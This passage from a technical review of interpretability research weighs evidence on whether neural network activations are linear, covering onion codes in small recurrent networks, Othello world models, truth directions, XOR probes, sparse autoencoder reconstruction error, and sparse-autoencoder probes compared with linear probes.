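Both linear interventions failed in networks of the two smallest sizes, although those networks solved the task. The gates, which control how much new input enters each part of the hidden state, explained the failure. In a network of size 1,024, the gates closed sharply at different times, so different tokens ended up in different entries. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so later tokens entered at ever smaller scales. Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion representation" because the network reads it by peeling off the largest layer first.

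For example, let the token vectors be $p = (1,0)$ and $q = (0,1)$, and let the scales for three positions be 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The sequence $p, q, p$ becomes $(1.09, 0.3)$. The first entry is larger, so the first token is $p$. Subtracting $p$ leaves $(0.09, 0.3)$, so the second is $q$, and subtracting $0.3q$ leaves $(0.09, 0)$, so the third is $p$. Projecting onto a fixed direction is not enough to read the second token. For sequences of two tokens, the first entry minus the second is 1.3 for $pp$, 0.7 for $pq$, −0.7 for $qp$ and −1.3 for $qq$, so no threshold separates the sequences ending in $p$ from those ending in $q$.

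The third intervention replaces the token at position $j$ by changing the hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Here $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors that set the scale. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which rules out exponential decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

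The scaled intervention also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate gates that close one after another, because each entry has its own scale. The evidence for an onion code is stronger in the small networks, because linear interventions failed there, as did probes that decoded the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear ones. A probe that removed one token at a time was 98% accurate. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input learned linear codes, which fits the idea that peeling depends on this feedback.

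Even so, the onion code is roughly additive as defined here. The hidden state is approximately a weighted sum, and a token at a given position contributes the same vector whatever the other tokens are. The intervention works only because this is roughly true. The code does violate Olah's condition of intensity as scaling, since a longer vector indicates an earlier position, not a stronger feature. A sparse dictionary with atoms $p$ and $q$ would reconstruct $(1.09, 0.3)$ exactly, but the coefficient of 1.09 would mean that $p$ is in the first and third positions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear function can recover each feature. The onion code roughly satisfies the first condition but fails the second.

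Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, because transformers also fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion code only for a GRU. Such a code is also less necessary in a transformer, because attention can access earlier tokens without packing the whole sequence into one vector.

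### Changing the labels in Othello

A transformer trained on the board game Othello once seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small model on sequences of moves, then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, linear probes were 62–75% accurate with the old labels and 99% with the new ones. Simple vector arithmetic on the relabelled board state also controlled the model's moves.

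The new labels remove an interaction between colour and turn. Let $m$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is $c = mt$, so $m = ct$. If the network stores $m$ along a vector $v$, the disc contributes $mv$ in the new labels and $ct\,v$ in the old ones. In the old labels, colour and turn therefore have an interaction term of $4v$, but only because the researchers chose colour as the cause.

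Later work supports the new description. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 90.8% accurate in the first layer and 99.5% in the last. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them.

A nonlinear probe could succeed with the old labels because it can multiply $m$ by $t$ itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a related problem with maps from a network's activations to hypothesised variables. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. A flexible nonlinear method's success is therefore weak evidence that the network's code is nonlinear.

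### Truth and negation

Relabelling is less simple for truth. Bürger and colleagues gave language models statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", along with versions that contain "not". Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated the activation at the end of the statement by

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

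where $\mu$ is the average activation for that topic and polarity, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are fixed vectors. In Llama 3 8B, true affirmative statements lay further along $t_P$ than false ones, even on topics left out of the fit, but for negated statements the order was reversed. In this formula, truth and polarity have an interaction term of $4t_P$. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

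For statements about cities, the product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not". A dictionary with separate atoms for truth, polarity and the match between city and country can therefore describe the activations by addition alone.

One can rename any interaction as a feature in this way, but the number of extra atoms matters. Representing truth requires only one extra atom, while representing occlusion requires new ones whenever surfaces move.

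### Reading an XOR

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. It provides a general test, because additivity requires

$$f(A,B) + f(\text{neither}) = f(A) + f(B)$$

The same equation holds for any weighted sum of the activation's entries, so no threshold on such a sum can separate $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ from the other two activations. If a linear probe can decode the XOR accurately, the interaction term is therefore not zero.

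*Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts Marks's 2024 observation that probes for the XOR of two features commonly succeed in language models, even for arbitrary pairs such as whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana". In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one contributor proposes a mechanism much like partial occlusion. If the same attention head carries both features, attention to one leaves less for the other. If the same neuron responds to both, one can bring it close to saturation, so that the other changes its output less. One feature's contribution then depends slightly on the other, even if the model has no use for their XOR.

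Contributors to the discussion expect most of these XOR directions to be faint. The toy model in *Compressed Computation* is consistent with this: the weights needed to read the XOR form a vector about 2.4 times as long as those for a basic feature, and a probe needs larger weights when the activations differ less along the direction it reads.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reduced each activation in Pythia models to separate truth scores for the individual statements, and found that reading an XOR from them required products of the scores. This test could not detect an XOR direction elsewhere in the activation.

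### The size of the interactions

The results on truth and XOR are good evidence that interaction terms exist in language models, but the evidence that they are large is weak. None of these experiments shows one feature routinely removing another's contribution, as an opaque surface hides what is behind it. Uselis and colleagues measured the largest shortfall from addition so far, in vision models, but their rescaling gave extra weight to small directions.

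Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network's representations of separate causes add, using data whose causes they knew. They trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes without showing the separate outputs. To predict the next token, a network has to estimate the state of every process. For two processes with two states each, it could store the probabilities $p$ and $q$ of their first states along separate directions. Or it could store the probabilities of joint states, such as the product $pq$, which are interaction terms.

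Storing the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while storing them jointly takes 242. After the network was trained on independent processes, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in its activations. A joint code would have needed 135 dimensions to contain the same share. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes impossible to separate without losing information, the networks still learned the separate code first and added dimensions later.

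*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to processes that interact and again finds separate estimates. Linear probes recovered these estimates with an $R^2$ of at least 0.998 after training, but the probes already reached 0.83 before training, so the number of dimensions is better evidence. These experiments show that small transformers tend to represent causes additively when the data allow it. They are weaker evidence about language, where causes are rarely so separable. The remaining 5% of the variance could also contain weak interactions.

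*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much features mix at each neuron in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is an SAE whose latents reconstruct several layers at once. On average, the largest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total absolute input. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 10% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction.

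This mixing is only an upper limit on interaction. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU's input, their effects add to give an output of 3, but the measure still counts the 1 as interaction. The amount of mixing also depends on the dictionary. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the smaller contributions raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The language model had not changed, so much of the apparent mixing came from the choice of features.

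Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 small towards compound concepts, for example using atoms for "canada" and "oil" to make it name the Keystone XL pipeline. The target word rose in the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. This result also isn't evidence of interaction, because the vector they added was the plain sum of the two atoms, with no product term. The compound meaning could have arisen in the layers that processed the sum.

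## What the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder shows

Structure that breaks the linear model should also appear in an SAE's reconstruction error, the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, which researchers often call "dark matter". The error shrinks as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero, which suggests that activations contain something other than a sparse sum of directions. This inference holds only if the error really does level off and the cause is in the activations rather than the SAE. Even then, the remaining error could be noise.

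### A floor under the error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For GPT-4, they fitted the error of an SAE with $n$ latents, of which $k$ can be active, with

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The first term falls as the number of latents $n$ grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With 32 active latents, the second term is 0.20. At 16 million latents, the size of the largest SAE, the first term is about 0.10, and halving it would take roughly 70 times as many latents. Unused latents are unlikely to explain the second term, because only 7% of the latents in the largest SAE had stopped activating.

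Gao and colleagues had no clear reason to expect a floor below which the error would not fall, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes their control experiment, in which the error fell with dictionary size $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.04}$ on Gaussian noise, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ on activations from GPT-2 small. At these rates, making the dictionary a thousand times larger leaves 76% of the error on the noise and 17% of the error on the activations. The error on the noise falls so slowly that it is hard to distinguish from a constant over the range of sizes that researchers can train.

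The error floor therefore comes from a curve fitted to trained SAEs, and an ideal dictionary need not have one. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing atoms densely throughout the space. It could do this for any data, so zero error would not show that the data are linear either.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when data vary along a single direction $v$, infinitely many TopK SAEs reach zero reconstruction error, and most of their atoms need not resemble the true feature. For example, two atoms can each lie 80° from $v$, on opposite sides. With equal coefficients, their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel and they reconstruct $v$ exactly, although each atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with it.

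*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits SAE errors without a floor, using vectors that represent the abstracts of scientific papers. For astronomy papers and 16 active latents, the fitted error is $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$. But the dictionaries in this study were far smaller than the largest one for GPT-4, so a floor could have been too small a part of the error to notice.

Researchers also disagree about how much error counts against the linear model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals between 0.13 and 0.40 for SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on various text and image models. It treats these residuals as small and as support for the assumption that representations are sparse.

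### Are the errors unusually harmful?

A small reconstruction error could still remove something the model needs. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) re-examined a finding by Wes Gurnee from earlier that year. Gurnee had replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random vectors did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed systematic rather than random.

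The random vectors were isotropic, meaning that the error was equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the activation space has 100 dimensions, but the activations vary in only 10 of them and only those 10 affect later layers. On average, an isotropic error has a tenth of its squared length in those 10 dimensions. An error that varies in the same way as the activations has all of its squared length in them, so it does much more harm even without any special structure.

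Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference between the two vectors as the direction of the error. They tested this baseline on about 2 million tokens in GPT-2 small. In layer 6, it changed the predictions about as much as the SAE reconstructions did. In other layers, its effect was generally closer to the SAE's than the effect of isotropic noise was, but the remaining gap varied considerably, and they don't explain why.

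Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already warned that isotropic noise was a poor baseline. However, their replacement moved an activation towards another vector, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction increased the effect, and a later note on Heimersheim and Mendel's report expresses less confidence in one of its two main results. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated Gurnee's test in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and found that SAE errors were about three times as harmful as random ones. That test used the same kind of baseline as Gurnee's, so it does not answer the objection to that baseline.

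If an SAE misses a linear feature that the model uses, its error will be more harmful than noise, so unusually harmful errors would not be evidence of nonlinearity.

A different experiment gives better evidence that dictionaries miss something about activations. A real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of the real latents. It concludes that real activations are not simply "bags of SAE latents". But the missing property could be a dependence between coefficients, like the one that shared contrast creates in photographs, and an additive model allows such dependence.

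### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted the linear functions on 150,000 of these and evaluated them on the rest.

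They first predicted the squared length of the error, which is a single number for each activation. They report an $R^2$ between 70% and 95%, though their results by layer also show lower values near both ends of the network. They then predicted the error vector itself with a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx + b}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e - (Bx+b)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

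The $R^2$ of this prediction, averaged over coordinates, ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. As noted in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this average is not the share of the total error that the map predicts, because some coordinates vary more than others.

In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted the total unexplained variance with $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ and the nonlinear part with a constant 0.122. The table shows what these fits imply.

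| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row is an extrapolation beyond any SAE tested. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as SAE width increased, but few SAEs were available for those layers.

Larger SAEs also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If missing features caused most of the remaining error, we would expect larger dictionaries to eliminate the error on particular tokens as they learned the relevant features. The stable pattern suggests that something else causes most of the error once a dictionary is large.

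### What each kind of error can come from

The terms "linear error" and "nonlinear error" describe how the error depends on the activation, not how the activation depends on its causes, so nonlinear error is not the same as nonlinear structure.

A missing linear feature usually leaves a linear error. Suppose activations are sums of two features,

$$x = s_1(1,0) + s_2(0,1)$$

and the dictionary has only the first atom, with the correct coefficient. The error is $(0, s_2)$, which is the second coordinate of $x$. A matrix that keeps this coordinate and deletes the other predicts the error perfectly.

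The encoder can produce a nonlinear error even when every feature is linear and the dictionary has the right atoms. Let the atoms be $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, let each feature be either absent or present with strength 1, and let the encoder compute

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5\,d_i\cdot x - 1.5)$$

When only the first feature is present, the latents are correct, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. They are also correct when only the second is present. When both are present, each dot product is 1.6, so both latents are 2.5 instead of 1. The error is then $-1.5(d_1+d_2)$, and it is zero in every other case. No linear prediction from the input can match this error, because a linear prediction that is zero for an empty input, for $d_1$ and for $d_2$ is also zero for their sum. A better encoder could solve this small example exactly, but linear readouts can't remove all the interference when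 features outnumber dimensions.

Missing linear features can also leave nonlinear error when many feature directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary has $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but lacks a third feature in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder gives the two known features their correct coefficients. A linear map that returns zero for both known features and for an empty input returns zero everywhere, so it can't predict the error left by the missing third feature.

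Engels, Smith and Tegmark had this kind of difficulty in a test on artificial data. They summed vectors from a set of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and hid some of the directions from a simulated SAE. Even without noise, the linear prediction did not fully recover the missing part. They think random directions imitate real features poorly, and the method worked better when they used the output of a real SAE as the data. Still, the failure shows that the size of the nonlinear error depends on how features overlap.

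Curved features can contribute to either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. If a dictionary has no atoms for a circle, the error is the point's position on the circle, and a linear projection of the activation onto the circle's plane can predict it. If eight atoms tile a circle of radius 1 and only one can be active, the mean squared error is 0.050. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is 0.050 times the point's position, which removes only 5% of the mean squared error. The remaining 95% is nonlinear.

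A failure of additivity can also end up in the linear error. If two causes together add a vector $c$ that neither adds alone, and $c$ is perpendicular to everything else, the activation's component along $c$ equals the contribution of $c$. A linear map can therefore recover this contribution, even though it comes from a product of two causes.

### Differences between the two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark propose that an activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense part, which could be noise or something like the magnitude codes in small recurrent networks. The SAE's error then has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense part, and "introduced error" from the SAE learning slightly wrong atoms or assigning wrong coefficients. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced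 by the SAE.

One test of the account used an SAE's output as artificial data, since its features are known. Noise added to this data simulated the dense part, and noise added to the SAE's reconstruction of the data simulated introduced error. The estimates of the dense part and the introduced error correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. This is good evidence that the method can separate the two kinds of noise, but weaker evidence about real SAEs, where introduced error depends on the activation in complicated ways.

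Further tests compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error on real activations. One checks whether a vector is a sum of linear features by trying to predict its squared length from a weighted sum of its entries. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4 when present. The squared length is 9 with only the first, 16 with only the second and 25 with both, and the weights $(3,4)$ give exactly these values. This method predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly. It predicted the squared length of the nonlinear part less well than that of the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the autoencoder missed.

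They also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from an SAE with 16,000 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. Automatic descriptions of the latents were also about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one original SAE. If the nonlinear error contained no linear features, we might expect larger differences.

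Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's next-token predictions, roughly in proportion to the size of the part. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions. The improvement doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains information of its own, because adding back any part of the error brings the reconstruction closer to an activation the model would normally produce.

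### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If encoder interference caused most of the nonlinear error, a stronger encoder should remove much of it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the atoms fixed and chose new coefficients with gradient pursuit, an iterative method that adds atoms one at a time. For each input, they allowed as many active atoms as the original SAE had used. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same.

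This counts against an explanation based only on wrong coefficients. It doesn't rule out introduced error, because the atoms were trained together with the old encoder and could themselves be wrong. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so it may miss the best combination of atoms.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network. These outputs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they caution that this figure may be misleading. The error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction, so the error and the reconstruction are related to some degree by definition.

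Claflin instead predicted the error from the SAE's latents, using weighted sums and products of pairs. The SAE had 50,000 latents for the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and each reconstruction in this test used only the 250 most active. Adding these terms reduced the error by 23%. Weighted sums supplied 95.5% of the correction and products 4.5%.

Claflin interprets the products as evidence that networks encode how features combine. However, most of the correction comes from weighted sums of latents, which an SAE's decoder already computes, so it amounts to choosing better atoms. The products contributed little, as in the work of Koromilas and colleagues, where product terms seldom lowered the squared error. When Claflin trained all the components together from the start, the products did more to preserve the model's predictions. Used alone, they reduced the harm to those predictions by 8.6%,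 compared with 50.9% for the weighted sums.

### Separating the possible causes

The error floor could have several causes at once. The table lists the main candidates, the kind of error each should produce, and an experiment that could identify that cause.

| Cause | Error it leaves | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features missing from the dictionary | Mostly linear | The error shrinks as the dictionary grows, and new atoms for it have clear meanings |
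| Encoder interference | Nonlinear | A stronger encoder with the same atoms reduces the error |
| Shrinkage of coefficients | Mostly linear | The error points along the activation, and rescaling the coefficients removes it |
| Dense noise | Linear if it has its own dimensions | The error falls as slowly as it does for Gaussian data |
| Curved features | Linear if missing, mostly nonlinear if tiled | Blocks of atoms reduce the error at a comparable level of sparsity |

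The linear error keeps falling as dictionaries grow, so rare features clearly account for part of the error. Shrinkage plays a smaller role. In the Gemma SAEs, reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If the linear prediction of the error only corrected this shrinkage, it would point in the same direction as the activation, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two.

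The evidence on dense noise is harder to interpret. The fits for Gemma leave a linear error of 0.06 at unlimited autoencoder width, which would be dense noise under the model used for the fits. But this estimate comes from subtracting two extrapolated curves, and a large set of very rare features could produce much the same errors over the available range of widths.

Curved features plausibly contribute to the error floor, but curvature alone doesn't imply a floor, because the error from tiling a circle keeps falling as the dictionary gains atoms. The error from features with many dimensions would be more persistent, particularly because tiling them uses atoms that could otherwise represent rare features. If these features caused much of the floor, grouping atoms into blocks should lower it. The block dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 small reconstructed activations slightly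 less well than ordinary SAEs, so there is no sign of a large effect. A better test would measure the nonlinear error of both designs over a range of widths and sparsity levels.

### Error nodes in circuits

Reconstruction error also appears when researchers trace how a model computes an answer. An attribution graph shows which latents influence one another and the output on a given prompt. Its error nodes represent what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Researchers can measure how much influence passes through these nodes but cannot say what they represent.

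*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports results from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who built such graphs for an 18-layer language model. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. One version had a separate dictionary for each layer, and another, a cross-layer transcoder, had latents that could contribute to several layers. Each version had 10 million latents in total.

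They measured the share of influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through an error node. It was 37% for the separate dictionaries and 61% for the cross-layer transcoder, so 39% still passed through errors in the better version. But much of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to meet an error node. The average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3, while a score for individual connections rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If we treat this score as the chance that one step avoids an error, the chance of avoiding errors along a whole path is

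$$0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$$

This rough calculation almost reproduces the two measured shares. If the score had stayed at 0.78, the shorter paths alone would have raised the result to 0.56. The language model was the same in both cases, so influence through error nodes depends heavily on how researchers build the dictionary and isn't a direct measure of nonlinear structure in the model.

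The share of variance left unexplained is also a poor measure of how the error affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions from their largest SAE into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. Another common measure compares this increase in loss with the increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros. By that measure, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance.

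A small part of the variance can even have most of the effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into two components, using directions chosen for their influence on the model's output. One component contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the same component from another concept's vector brought that other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced. The directions did not come from an SAE, and the study did not test whether an SAE would miss the small component. But it shows that a dictionary could explain 93% of the variance and still leave out most of what matters for a task.

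## When a linear dictionary is good enough

Whether a linear dictionary is good enough depends on its purpose. Researchers use dictionaries to rebuild data, to name what is present, to change an image or a model's behaviour through one atom, and to explain how a computation works. The six-pixel strip, in which surface B covers part of surface A, has an exact linear code of 4 times the visible fragment of A plus 1 times B. This code is ideal for storing the strip but less useful for identifying the surfaces, because the fragment's shape depends on where B lies. Deleting B from the code also gives the wrong picture.

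### Restoring images

Denoising is the best case for the linear model. Random noise spreads evenly over all the dimensions of a patch, but a few atoms can represent the picture. Suppose an 8×8 patch is a sum of two known atoms plus noise with a variance of 400 per pixel. Projecting the patch onto the two atoms keeps 2 of its 64 dimensions, which reduces the noise variance to 12.5 per pixel. If occlusion makes a third atom necessary, the remaining variance is 18.75. Using the wrong combination rule reduces accuracy somewhat, but the projection removes most of the noise either way. In practice, the algorithm also makes errors when it chooses atoms from the noisy patch.

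K-SVD, a standard sparse-dictionary method, alternates between choosing a few atoms for each patch and updating the atoms. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) instead used a trained network to compute the coefficients, with 64 small atoms that could appear anywhere in the image. Its denoising was competitive with K-SVD's, and it ran about 10 times faster on a CPU and 100 times faster on a GPU. *Deep K-SVD Denoising* (2019) trained K-SVD as a network, which brought it closer to the leading deep denoisers of the time. Some of K-SVD's earlier shortfall therefore came from how engineers had tuned it, not from the sparse dictionary. The remaining gap can't be attributed to occlusion either, because deep denoisers differ from K-SVD in many ways.

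The convolutional model also worked for inpainting, which means filling in missing pixels. The method fits the coefficients to the known pixels only:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|M\Big(x-\sum_i a_i s_i\Big)\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|s_i|$$

Here $M$ sets the missing pixels to zero. If pixel 4 of the strip is missing and $\lambda$ is small, the other five pixels still give coefficients close to 4 and 1, and the sum fills in a value close to the correct value of 1.

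A linear dictionary is not good enough for removing surface B. Setting B's coefficient to zero leaves $(4,4,0,0,0,0)$, but A alone would look like $(4,4,4,4,0,0)$. A model with masks and depth can get this right if it has learned A's full shape from other images, but its search is harder. In the earlier example with twelve candidate surfaces, depth order multiplied the number of combinations by about 17. Even Dai and colleagues' model, which avoids searching over depth orders, missed at least one bar in nearly half its runs on simple artificial images. The extra work is worthwhile for separating or removing objects, but there is little reason to do it for denoising.

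For compression, the atoms don't need to correspond to anything in the scene. Principal components needed fewer bits than ICA's edge-like atoms in tests by Eichhorn and colleagues.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Accurate reconstruction of activations is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

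Better reconstruction may not help with other tasks. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160m to reconstruct activations better. Classifiers trained on its latents were 93.71% accurate over eight tasks, compared with 93.69% for classifiers trained on the original SAE's latents. The paper presents this only as a check that better reconstruction did no harm.

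### Probes against simple baselines

To identify which concepts are present, a researcher needs latents that are active exactly when their concepts are present. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to compute one weighted sum of the whole activation.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

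Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, first from five baseline methods and then with SAE probes added. They did this because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would make SAEs look better than they are. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They expected SAEs to do better with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, because using a small set of meaningful latents should reduce overfitting. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

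Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs when they took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues initially found a similar gain on 60 of their datasets, where SAE probes won 19.6% of the time with this pooling, up from 2.2% with only the last token. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters but warns against attributing every disagreement to it, because the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and methods of combining tokens.

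Newer designs have not clearly changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published in 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant trend. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reported two new designs that outperformed other SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but the improvement on the 113 datasets was only marginal.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They tested the probes on requests from other datasets, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe on the full activation had an AUC of 0.999 on this new data, while single latents did much worse. Small groups of latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but worse on the new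 data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

The best argument for SAEs is that they need no labels, so they can find things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. They corrected the data before training the linear probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find faults in datasets, though they later found the same faults by examining what a simple classifier responded to.

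*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows a success and a limitation of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in a model of physics data. The SAE had separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity, which principal component analysis combined into one direction. But no single latent passed the validation tests for the error in a reconstructed angle, which a linear probe predicted with an AUC of 0.925.

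### Why the probes win

A linear probe is itself a linear method, so its success counts against the SAE but not against linear representation. Harmful intent was almost perfectly readable from a weighted sum of the activation. To see how an SAE can make such a concept harder to find, let $w$ be the probe's weights and $e$ the reconstruction error. The probe's score is then

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot b+\sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot e$$

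The concept may depend on many latents. If 100 latents contribute equally and independently to the score, any 20 of them account for 20% of its variance, so their sum has a correlation of only 0.45 with the full score. The SAE's reconstruction error may also contain part of the concept. Smith and colleagues tested this by training probes on the SAE's reconstructions. AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on new data. This fits Engels, Smith and Tegmark's finding that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector.

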